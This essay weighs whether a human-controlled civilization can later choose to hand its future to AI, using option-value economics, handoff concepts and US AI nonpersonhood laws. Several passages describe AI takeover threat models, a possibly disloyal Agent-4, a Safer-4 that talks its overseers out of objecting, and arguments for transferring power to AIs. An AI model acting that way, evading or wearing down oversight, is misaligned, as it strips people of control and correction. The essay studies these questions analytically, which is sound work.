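# Can a human-controlled civilization still choose to hand the future to AI later?

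## The claim that humanity can hand over to AI later

AI succession would mean AI systems replacing humans as the ones who decide how civilization develops, whether or not humans survive. Some writers on AI regard it as the catastrophe that AI safety research exists to prevent. Others think it could be a good outcome, given the right AIs. Many people who are unsure think humans should stay in control for now, consider the question, and hand over later if that turns out to be right. This position depends on the claim that a civilization still under human control can choose succession later if it then judges succession right.

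At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The quarrel apparently ended their friendship. Scott Alexander retells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He also discusses the effective accelerationists, a movement for faster technological progress that states on its website that it has no affinity for biological humans.

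### What the premise does in the argument for caution

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, states the premise plainly. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he proposed hard caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs, tight enough to prevent anyone from building AI that is better than human experts at nearly everything. To readers who fear losing the benefits of such systems, he answered that "we can always choose, as a species, to develop them later", once people judge them safe and preferably can prove it. He added that going back is very unlikely once the systems exist. In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his 2025 rewrite, *Keep the Future Human*, he still leaves humanity the option of going further, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue.

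Aguirre is talking about building machines, but in his argument a decision to build highly superhuman systems is already close to a decision to hand the world over to them. He thinks human institutions almost certainly could not control such systems. In a later version of the essay he connects the two explicitly, saying that humanity may one day decide that machines should run the world, if people can convince themselves that the machines would do it better and would treat them well.

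The reasoning runs as follows. Nobody knows today whether succession would be right. If humans keep control and later find that it is, they can hand over then, and they have lost only time. If they hand over now and it was a mistake, they probably cannot take control back. So anyone who is undecided should want humans to keep control. The argument asks very little of its audience, which is much of its appeal. Someone who thinks succession will probably turn out to be good can accept it too, because waiting seems to leave that person's preferred future available. (The worth of keeping a choice open while one learns more goes by the name of option value.)

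All this changes if humanity could lose the option to hand over later. Keeping control would then also risk a permanent mistake, and an undecided person would have to compare two such risks rather than weigh one against a safe default. Two related questions are separate from this one: whether AIs in charge might hand decisions back to humans, as *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests they could, and how much humanity would lose simply by waiting.

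### Two kinds of handoff

Handoff is a wider term than succession. It covers any case in which humans give AIs a position of trust, decision-making, or both. The humans may be one programmer, a company, a government or the whole species. Handoffs differ in how many decisions they cover, how openly they happen and how easily the humans could reverse them. AI succession is a lasting handoff of decision-making on the scale of a civilization.

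Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes a trust handoff from a decision handoff. A trust handoff means that AIs could take over if they tried, so humans rely on them not to try. A decision handoff means that AIs make the important decisions in practice, even if humans formally approve them. In programming, for example, someone who lets the AI model Claude write most of a codebase has handed off trust if Claude could have added security holes unnoticed. Someone who stops thinking about how to organize the files and accepts whatever Claude proposes, unless it is obviously insane, has handed off decisions.

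Kokotajlo's large examples come from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by his forecasting group. In one, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 help secure the network they run on, advise the company's leaders and design their own successor. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it is not, the company is lost, and quite possibly the world. In the other, a committee has formal authority over a system named Safer-4, which negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee members raise no objections, because whenever they did so in the past, Safer-4 patiently talked them round and the objection only wasted time. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who leaves the kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore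 the king's.

Kokotajlo expects the trust handoff to come first, sometimes long before the other. He finds it hard to imagine AIs making all the important decisions under controls good enough to stop them from taking over if they tried. It is easy to imagine humans still making the important decisions when AIs could take over if they tried, and this arrangement can be sensible. A nonprofit's board may be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but still decline to hire the candidate because they would take the organization in a direction the board does not want.

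The premise concerns a decision handoff that humanity makes on purpose. But the trust handoff, the point at which AIs could take over if they tried, may come earlier and unannounced. After that, humans keep the later choice only as long as the AIs let them.

Onni, in *Words of What Could Be*, doubts that terms like "trust handoff" describe anything that happens at a particular time. Kokotajlo's ideal outcomes include a world that never hands off trust because its AIs watch one another, but his mildest case of trust handoff is also a set of AIs that watch one another. Similarly, the employees of most companies could wreck them if they all agreed to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, but it would be odd to say that shareholders have handed off trust to the working class. Onni adds that without a clear way to tell whether a handoff has happened, nobody could show that a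 prediction of one by a given date was wrong. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks and balances, and whether one AI holds power or many competing AIs do.

Kokotajlo granted that the concepts should be easier to measure and asked for better terms. He drew the distinction so that he can specify which kind of handoff he means when he tells people that their plan amounts to an early one. He expects them to deny it and point out that humans will still sign off on everything.

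I would not be much of a problem for the premise if the dispute were only about vocabulary, but it goes further than that.

Humanity can choose to hand over later only if there is a point at which it says yes or no. Onni, a reader of Kokotajlo's post, thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. Another reader described a president who makes every decision personally but relies on briefings that an AI wrote, which starts to look like a decision handoff in disguise.

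Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, gives a partial answer in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger expects even a slow handoff to include some discrete decisions, because AIs would eventually need control over the legal system and somebody would have to grant it. That seems right for formal authority, but it is less convincing for the vizier, who runs the kingdom without any change in the law.

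### What the later choice requires

Aguirre's claim depends on at least five conditions, each of which faces a different threat.

1. People may still raise the question. In a society that treats talk of machine minds as wicked or absurd, nobody may get as far as weighing succession. The threat is taboo, including taboo in the form of exclusion laws, statutes that deny AI systems legal personhood or declare that they cannot be conscious.

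2. People would respond to good reasons for handing over, if there were any. The threat is value drift, a change in what people care about that does not come from better reasons or evidence. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people respond poorly to moral reasons as it is: if a superintelligent AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was a very serious matter, most probably would not care much.

3. The decision rests with humanity, and not with a ruler who excludes it. Aguirre writes "as a species", though he concedes in a note that nobody has solved the problem of agreeing who "we" are. The threat is permanent authoritarian rule. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists very stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk.

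4. People can build a good successor, meaning an AI or a civilization of AIs to which it would be right to hand over, and can recognize one. The threat is the loss of technical capacity.

5. Somebody takes the decision before events settle the matter. The threat is competition that moves power to AIs without anyone deciding that it should. Aguirre himself presses this point hard. He argues that rival companies and countries will inevitably delegate control away, and that caps on computation will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. So on his own account the option to wait depends on a gate that gets harder to hold shut the longer the wait goes on.

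If any one condition fails, the result is foreclosure, the loss of the later choice for a time or for good. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold about 59% of the time. The chances are surely not independent, since a permanent ruler could also enforce the taboo and stop the research. Some losses are also much easier to undo than others, since a later parliament can repeal a law. Even so, saying that humanity can "always" hand over later is a strong claim, because it requires all five conditions to hold.

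The fourth condition includes two abilities, building a good successor and being able to tell that it is good, and a civilization could easily have the first without the second. Before any large handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, real aptitude for philosophy, a willingness to revise their values, preferences that stay stable unless good reasons change them, immense cognitive superiority, and a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as running a company. People could in principle test for most of these. Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten is harder to check. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, if they were distinct individuals, if they cared about things like art and philosophy, and if they did not replace humans by force. He thinks humanity might be unlucky on the first of these, because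 consciousness may attach to only a tiny subset of useful ways of processing information.

### Being able to choose, and choosing well

Aguirre claims that humanity *can* choose to hand over later. Suppose that in two centuries a good successor exists and no law or ruler prevents a handover. Humanity can then choose succession in every ordinary sense, but it may still refuse out of habit or self-interest. For someone who accepted delay because succession might prove right, that refusal is as bad as a prohibition. The argument for caution therefore needs the stronger claim that humanity *would* hand over whenever that is right.

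Humanity might also hand over wrongly, to AIs that only look like good successors. This chance has to be counted separately from the chance of a good handover, because whatever makes people quicker to say yes tends to raise both. A public that sympathizes easily with machines will be less likely to turn away a good successor and more likely to accept a bad one. Better judgment helps with both errors, which is why the second condition and the recognition half of the fourth matter so much. The errors can also occur together. Kokotajlo, for example, expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

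The premise can therefore fail while humans remain free to do as they like. A high probability of some eventual handover is also poor evidence for the premise, since the handover might go to the wrong AIs.

### Two early doubts

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked which unaligned AIs, meaning those not trying to do what humans want, would be good successors. He counted an AI as a good successor if one would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI.

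Christiano distrusted the intuition that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He thought it comes from picturing AIs as children, when it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some analogue of profit. He also separated two claims that compassionate people tend to conflate, that the welfare of AIs matters and that humans should welcome whatever AIs decide to do with the universe. Developers may be able to make a PepsiCo-like AI that is better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who then argued against it would look like a moral monster.

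Even so, he thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, partly because of the golden rule. If alignment is very hard, humans are in roughly the same position toward an unaligned AI as they would be toward aliens, holding all the power because they arrived first. A good cosmic citizen might prefer handing the future to the AI to gambling on extinction. He found this argument extremely compelling for an AI drawn from the same distribution of possible civilizations as humanity, but confusing for the AIs that people are likely to build. When forced to guess, he estimated that unaligned successors could recover about 25% of the expected value that humanity would lose by failing to align its AI. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

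Christiano accepts the premise. He would strongly prefer aligned AI even to a probable good successor, because it keeps every option open and leaves time to think. Still, he called the question of which AIs would be good successors neglected and time-sensitive, and at the time it was his best guess at the most important question in moral philosophy. Most moral philosophy can wait until humanity has solved alignment, but a good successor was his plan B in case alignment proved too difficult, and people will need to know which AIs qualify before they fall back on it. This casts doubt on "later", since humanity may face the choice early and under pressure, with the fourth condition unmet because everyone assumed there would be time.

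Bentham's Bulldog wants the handoff to happen, arguing that AIs could surpass humans in virtue, intellect and speed. On this view, blind evolution left people only moderately virtuous, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind. A world with superintelligence will also face decisions that are too hard and come too fast for human institutions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of a world run on the correct values, and that an unguided world, the likely result of continued human control, would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses imply that permanent human control would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best achievable future. They depend heavily on the view that almost all future value rests on correctly answering questions that philosophers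 still disagree about, such as how to value additional happy lives.

Bentham's Bulldog says the essay is about whether to hand off and leaves open when, but that its argument should make people somewhat worried about short-term actions to prevent handoff, because they lower the odds that it ever happens. This worry applies to efforts to make it harder for AIs to take government decisions, but not to limits on profit-maximizing AIs that run private firms.

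Bentham's Bulldog also questions whether it is less risky for humans to hold power that may pass to AIs than for AIs to hold power that may pass to humans. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and an early handoff could include a legal process for taking power back, something like a constitutional convention. Yet the same passage includes the premise, almost in Aguirre's words, that people can always keep power for a while and then turn things over to AI. If that were reliably true, short-term prevention would do little lasting harm, so the warning has force only if restrictions made now can outlast the reasons for them.

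Bentham's Bulldog also predicts that AIs will eventually be so far ahead that humans probably will not make most of the important decisions, whatever anyone intends today. If so, a restriction passed now is unlikely to keep AIs out of power forever, but it could still affect which AIs gain power and whether humans have any say in that.

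## What the option is worth if it can be lost

The case for waiting rests on a result from environmental economics. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The city could build the road later, but it could not get the forest back after building it. Nobody knows what the forest will be worth to Parisians in thirty years. Henry proved that planners who simply compare a best estimate of that worth with the value of the road will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they do not mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) contains a similar result about the development of wild land.

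The proof is short in the later version by Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*. Someone has to decide whether to develop a tract of land, either now or in a second period. Development is irreversible, and the planner knows the present benefits of each course but not the future ones. Compare two planners who both leave the land alone at first. One learns nothing in the meantime and so, in the second period, picks the course with the better average. The other finds out what each course is really worth before choosing again, and picks the one that is in fact better. If P and D are the future benefits of preserving and developing, the second planner's advantage is

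OV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This advantage is the option value. It cannot be negative, because the average of the better outcome is always at least as high as the better of the two averages. A planner who develops at once gets none of it, since there is nothing left to decide when the news arrives.

Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild perennial relative of corn found in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. They suppose a 25% chance that preserving its habitat leads to a cheaper crop, worth at most $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing the land pays, yielding at most $7 billion. The average future benefit is $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so developing the land now is justified only if the present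 benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

An option can be worth a lot and still be worth giving up, because the costs of waiting sometimes exceed its value. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives a general rule for business investment, which is to go ahead only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

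### What has to be true for waiting to pay

According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, this kind of option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. AI succession plausibly involves all three. But the economists also made some assumptions that are reasonable for forests and much less reasonable for civilizations.

The most important assumption is that waiting leaves the choice available. In Fisher and Hanemann's model, any land left undeveloped in the first period is still there in the second, and the planner can do anything with it. The model excludes the possibility that the forest burns down or that a rival builds on it first. In the argument about succession, people disagree about whether waiting does leave the choice available.

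The economists' planner also makes both decisions with the same aims and acts on what the research shows. The "max" in the formula stands for somebody choosing the better course. Over a century or two, somebody else will make the later decision, and they may want different things or may not look at the evidence.

Hanemann and Fisher (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the case that Arrow and Fisher studied "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. The corn fits this description, since botanists found it by searching the mountains. Matthew Barnett, a writer who favors faster AI development, thinks AI is different. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safe because people used them at scale and fixed what went wrong, and that halting development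 mostly interrupts this process.

If that is right, it is a serious problem for any plan to stop building AI and take time to think. It is less of a problem for the premise, because people can deploy AIs widely while keeping the power to overrule them, and learn a great deal that way. But they cannot observe how the AIs behave once nobody can overrule them, which is perhaps what they would most like to know.

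Another restriction is that Fisher and Hanemann prove their result only for all-or-nothing choices, in which the planner develops the whole tract or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends the result to a wider range of problems than economists had generally recognized, but it still fails in some cases. A gradual handoff might be one of them. The example that follows treats succession as a single decision, which simplifies the arithmetic but probably makes the case for waiting look slightly stronger than it is.

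### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that handing the future to a good successor is worth 1, handing it to a bad one is worth 0, and keeping it under human control is worth 0.5. Suppose also that the successor has a 0.4 chance of being good, and that waiting will reveal whether it is good or bad.

Handing over now is worth 0.4, and never handing over is worth 0.5. If humanity waits and the option is secure, it hands over in the 40% of cases where the successor is good and keeps control in the rest, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. So the option adds 0.2 to the value of keeping control.

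Suppose the option survives with probability s. Waiting is worth 0.7 if it survives and 0.5, the value of the human future, if it does not, so the average is 0.5 + 0.2s. With the 59% survival probability from the earlier illustration with five conditions, the average is 0.62.

The survival chance, s, is often easier to think about in terms of the hazard rate, k, which is the chance of losing the option in any one year, given that it has lasted so far. If k stays constant for T years, then s = exp(−kT). Even a hazard of 1% a year leaves a survival chance of only 0.37 after a century. Waiting is then worth 0.57, and the option has lost nearly two thirds of its value.

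Waiting is still better, though, and with these numbers it would be better even if s were zero, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Someone who waits and loses the option misses an improvement but still has the better of the two original bets. For this person, the premise strengthens the case for human control but isn't essential to it.

The option's chance of surviving matters much more to people who are hopeful about AI. If the chance of a good successor is 0.6, handing over now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.3s, where s is the chance that the option survives. Waiting is then better only if s is above one third. If the chance of a good successor is 0.8, waiting is better only if s is above three quarters.

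The value of the future in which humanity has lost the choice also matters a great deal. So far it has been 0.5, the same as any other human future. But some of the things that could close off succession, such as a permanent tyranny that bans it, would probably make the future worse in other ways too. Suppose losing the choice means a human future worth only 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.6s, which beats handing over now only if s is greater than 0.5. At a hazard of 1% a year, s drops below 0.5 after about 69 years.

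The table gives the value of waiting for a century under both assumptions. Handing over now is worth 0.4 throughout.

| Yearly chance of losing the option | Chance it survives a century | Value of waiting if foreclosure leaves 0.5 | Value of waiting if foreclosure leaves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

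In the last column, a 1% chance each year of losing the option makes an immediate gamble on an unknown successor look better than waiting a century. I don't take this as a recommendation, because it assumes that every way of losing the option is nearly as bad as a bad successor, and a legal ban alone need not be nearly that bad. But it does mean that the caution of waiting isn't enough to settle the question.

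The option's value depends on whether humanity learns what makes a good successor before it loses the option, not on whether the option lasts for an arbitrary period such as a century. If humanity has a 2% chance of learning the answer in any given year and a 1% chance of losing the option, it learns the answer first two times out of three. These odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the pace of the research helps as much as halving the yearly chance of losing the option.

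The example also generously assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose later generations judge correctly 80% of the time, whichever kind of successor they face, and act on their judgment. Waiting with a secure option is then worth 0.6, down from 0.7. If they are right only 60% of the time, it is worth 0.5, the same as never handing over. Below 60% accuracy, they would be better off without the choice.

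### Closures that end

Some closures end, although everything above treats a lost option as lost for good. Let m be the chance per year that a closed choice reopens. In the long run, the choice is open for a share m/(k + m) of the time. With a 1% yearly chance of closing and a 2% yearly chance of reopening, open periods last 100 years on average and closed ones 50, so the choice is open two thirds of the time. A choice that is open today has about a 68% chance of being open a century from now, compared with 37% if closures never end.

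Even this understates how much recovery helps. A civilization that decides in favor of succession while the option is closed can try again when it reopens, and loses only the years in between. As long as m stays above zero, the option will eventually return. It is permanently lost only if m is zero, so the premise depends mainly on how many closures are permanent, and much less on how often closures happen.

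Suppose that the choice has a 1% chance of closing each year, and that one closure in ten is permanent. The chance of permanent loss is then at most 0.1% a year, so humanity has at least a 90% chance of avoiding it for a century. This supports the premise fairly well, if one in ten is the right figure. Over a thousand years, however, that minimum falls to 37%, and any constant risk of permanent loss, however small, will eventually eliminate the option.

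The yearly chance of permanently losing the option need not stay constant. A civilization that takes the problem seriously might reduce it, and then the option could last indefinitely. If the chance starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years, the option has about a 49% chance of never being lost. Someone who believes that humanity can *always* hand over later therefore has to believe that permanent loss is unlikely and will become less likely over time.

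### Whether the option survives where it is needed

People who study the long-term future have already had a similar dispute about human extinction. In 2014 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that if humanity survives, it always has the option of letting itself go extinct later, so someone unsure whether the future will be good or bad should favor survival for now and leave the decision to wiser descendants. Aguirre's argument has the same structure and also uses the word "always".

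Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, object that the option exists mostly in futures where it isn't needed. They consider a slightly different choice, whether to settle space or stay home. To choose better than people could today, later generations would need better values or a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to be willing to act on moral reasons against strong economic incentives, and coordinated enough to keep any group from setting off on its own. The option is worth something only above a fairly high threshold on these points, and a civilization that clears it would probably have settled space in a decent way anyhow. In most of the worst futures, indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and they would not choose to stay home.

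They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Suppose that preventing suffering turns out to matter far more than creating happiness. Settling space is then worth −100 if indifferent agents do it and −10 if good agents do. If the agents can choose to stay home, the good ones do, which raises their outcome from −10 to 0, but the outcome with indifferent agents stays at −100. In a rough model where the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, they estimate that the option is worth 0.07.

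Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, makes the same complaint about altruists who concentrate on preventing extinction and leave the prevention of suffering to later generations. Their plan works if careful, modest and compassionate people end up in control, but most of the bad futures would then already be ruled out. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return by accident. Rozendal, in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a 2019 philosophy thesis, argues that the option is worth something only if a future civilization is both able and willing to change course, and that such a civilization is unlikely to be heading for disaster.

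This objection does not automatically apply to AI succession. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, collects several statements of the objection. It is almost true by definition in the case of extinction, because the selfishness and disorder that make a future terrible also prevent people from choosing to end it. But whether a particular AI would be a good successor depends largely on that AI, so a well-run human civilization could also encounter a good successor and then hand over the future to it.

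The value of waiting depends on the chance that the option survives in worlds where handing over would be right. In the worked example, humanity uses the option only if the successor is good, so its survival in other worlds adds no value. Suppose the option always survives when the successor is bad, but only 20% of the time when the successor is good. Its overall chance of survival is then 68%, but waiting is worth only 0.54. If the chance were 68% whether the successor was good or bad, waiting would be worth 0.64.

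One reason to expect such a pattern is that handing over does the most good where humans are running things badly, and people there may also be least able or willing to do it. If the human future is equally likely to be well run, with a value of 0.9, or badly run, with a value of 0.1, the average is still 0.5. The chance of a good successor is still 0.4 in both cases. A secure option then adds 0.04 to the well-run future, where there is little left to improve, and 0.36 to the badly run one, so nine tenths of the option's value comes from the badly run future.

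If the option survives 90% of the time in well-run worlds and 10% of the time in badly run ones, its average survival chance is 50%. By the simple formula it would be worth 0.1, but it is actually worth 0.036, less than a fifth of the original 0.2.

Waiting is still better than handing over now in this version, at 0.536 against 0.4, but almost entirely because human control was the better bet to begin with. I picked 90% and 10% to make the effect easy to see. The actual strength of the connection depends on what closes the option. A prosperous society with a firm taboo against machine minds might lose the option while governing itself well, and a chaotic one might hand over too readily, to the wrong AIs.

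Gloor concludes that option value still makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, though not overwhelmingly so, for three reasons. First, some risk of a bad outcome remains even after long and careful reflection, so wise descendants would still have something to fix. Second, they will know more about the world and may discover considerations that change which risks look largest. Third, the views people eventually adopt may correlate with how well the future turns out by the standards of those views. If many people come to care about creating flourishing lives, for example, the future will probably contain more of them.

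The first two reasons apply to succession with little change. A well-run civilization might still find that a good successor would do better, and it might learn this through research nobody has thought of yet. The third reason could also help, if a society that comes to favor a handover for good reasons has also kept laws that allow it and the technical skills to do it.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the option is worth most to someone who trusts future people and is mainly unsure which moral view is correct, because future people can work on that question. It is worth nothing to someone whose main worry is that future people will not care. Similarly, someone who is unsure about succession because nobody yet knows whether AIs are conscious has a good reason to wait for an answer. Someone who already thinks a good successor is likely, and fears that humans will cling to power whatever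 they learn, has much less reason to wait.

One commenter on the 2023 post argued that the case for keeping the option open is strongest when the person who keeps it open will also be the one to use it. Even then, people can lose their ideals or become selfish, and humanity as a whole may choose the opposite of what the commenter would. The commenter compared this to AIs that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first reflect for a long time on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The delay would not reassure anyone else. Another commenter noted that options can have negative value, since keeping the future open also keeps open the possibility of losing control of it. The worked example includes a mild case of an option with negative value, where the judges are right less than 60% of the time.

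### Whether this would favor delaying everything

If irreversibility and ignorance are reasons to wait, it may seem that people should have postponed nearly every large change in history. Barnett raised this objection in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett listed possible reasons why effective altruists prefer AI safety to acceleration. One was that delay preserves option value, and Barnett replied that the same idea would have been a reason to delay the industrial revolution.

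A user named emre kaplan argued that extra time lowers the risk of getting stuck with a poor outcome, because the changes AI brings are very likely irreversible and people are still learning about AI as they study it. Raising the chance of utopia over mediocrity by 2 percent seemed to kaplan far more important than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett answered that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and large changes are just less reversible than small ones. The argument therefore comes down to a general rule of delaying large changes, Barnett said, and that rule would have delayed many kinds of material and moral progress. Another user, Michael_PJ, doubted that people at the time could have used whatever they learned by delaying industrialization, but thought that delay might have been right if they could have. Michael_PJ added that things going well overall does not show that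 caution would have been the wrong attitude beforehand.

I think Michael_PJ's first remark is the best reply, because Barnett's summary leaves out learning. In the economists' formula, if no information arrives before the second decision, the two planners are in the same position and the option value is zero, however large and irreversible the change. I doubt anyone in eighteenth-century Britain could have learned much about factories and steam power by not building them. Industrialization also came in many separate steps, people could correct some of the bad ones as they went, and waiting meant more years of poverty. Option value therefore gives little support for delaying industrialization. It gives more support when people can learn a lot before committing and the commitment comes all at once, and the disagreement about AI is partly over whether it fits that description.

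Barnett made a stronger version of the argument in 2026. Barnett argued that there is no clear historical case in which a general principle of caution before momentous events proved right in hindsight. Barnett also argued that caution is not a neutral default, because a society can usually be cautious only by restricting what its members may do. On this view, anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future has to show that the delay would put the world on a lastingly better course, since it might only postpone the same transition.

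The last demand is fair, and it applies to the worked example. Waiting was worth 0.7 there because humanity used the time to find out which successor was good and then acted on the answer. If humanity waits for a century and power then passes to whatever AIs exist by then, with the same 0.4 chance that they are good, the outcome is worth 0.4, the same as if humanity had handed over power at the start.

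## Taboos and laws against recognising machine minds

A taboo against machine minds could stop people from learning which AIs would make good successors, and from acting on that knowledge. Careful scientists would avoid the subject, and a politician who proposed handing power to AIs would end their own career.

One way a civilization could lose the option of handing the future to AI starts with unease about machines that appear to have minds. The unease becomes a norm, and serious people stop treating such minds as a possibility. Legislators then write the norm into law. Researchers and advocates take the law to mean the matter is settled and move to other work. Eventually nobody with influence is in a position to suggest a change.

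Surveys have recorded the unease and four American states have passed laws, but the norm in between is harder to observe. Legislation has deterred researchers in at least one other field, but there is little sign of that here so far, and the last step, silence, is conjecture. The steps also need not come in this order, since the first law to rule out personhood for AI was mostly about animals and rivers.

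### Public unease

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, questioned a total of about 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. Sixty-nine percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, so at least 40% must have both supported a ban and held this view.

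The items on rights and respect were about AIs assumed to be sentient, so respondents did not have to decide whether any real system is. Someone could support rights for a sentient AI and still believe that no chatbot will ever be sentient. The answers are also three years old and predate the recent run of bills specifically about AI.

Even so, respondents don't seem to find the subject unthinkable. Most objected to building sentient machines, which is compatible with taking such machines seriously. Exclusion laws take nearly the opposite approach, letting companies build whatever they like but denying in advance that the result could be a person or, in some versions, could have a mind.

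A taboo also needs nearly everyone to agree, and that agreement may not last. *AI rights will divide us* predicts that some people will form strong emotional bonds with human-like AIs and press for the AIs to have rights, while others will see those rights as too costly or risky.

### How AI got into the statutes

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties. Corporations have it, which is why they can own property and go to court. AI systems do not have it under current American law, so a statute that denies it to them changes little at first.

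Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces how Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative, proposed to deny personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. She told a committee that the farm industry had raised the issue with her because it worried about legal rights for livestock. When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was pressing for nonhuman personhood, she said no but called the bill "proactive". Her example involving machines was a Texas brothel that had supposedly planned to give its robots workers' rights.

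The first draft might have covered human beings, because they are animals, and corporations, because they are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week, Nichols returned with a version that added the word "nonhuman" and protected existing corporations. One state senator said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5.

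Utah followed in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said that he had laughed when a constituent suggested the idea, and then read about environmentalists who wanted personhood for rivers. Utah's law denies legal personhood to eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Brooks's colleagues passed the bill despite hearing about a poll in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. Such laws can therefore pass well before the public supports them, or even when the public disagrees.

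Since 2025 the bills have concentrated on AI. The LessWrong post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a survey of the legislation, counts twelve states with such bills since 2022 and four where they have passed. According to the post, some sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, some want to protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and some have religious reasons. Wisconsin's bill would have barred AI systems from marrying. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

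Ohio's House Bill 469 is the most philosophical of these bills. *Ohio House Bill 469*, another LessWrong post, quotes its central clauses, under which AI systems would count as "nonsentient entities" for all purposes under state law, could hold no form of legal personhood, and could not "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to *imago dei*, the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), he told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be human, and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient".

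The reason for a ban affects how long it might last. A legislator who worries about liability could change their mind if somebody designed a good liability rule, but no experiment would persuade someone who believes that God gave minds only to humans. Religious traditions can still be flexible about legal status. The idea of a fictional person is traditionally credited to a commentary by Pope Innocent IV in 1250, which explained how a monastery could have certain rights without a soul.

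The states with exclusion bills had reached very different stages by late 2026.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023, but only as a general definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law by September 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026; not law by September |
| Ohio | In House committee in March 2026; not law by September |
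| Wisconsin | Bill considered early in 2026; not law by September |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending in June 2026; not law by September |
| Kentucky | Proposal announced in September 2026 |

North Dakota may not belong in the group. Liebman points out that its legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a rule for interpreting other statutes. Ohio's bill was still waiting for a committee report in the March version of the Ohio Legislature's page *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends this month. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, who also wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Her involvement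 and the lopsided vote in Oklahoma suggest that a change of party in a statehouse would not automatically bring repeal.

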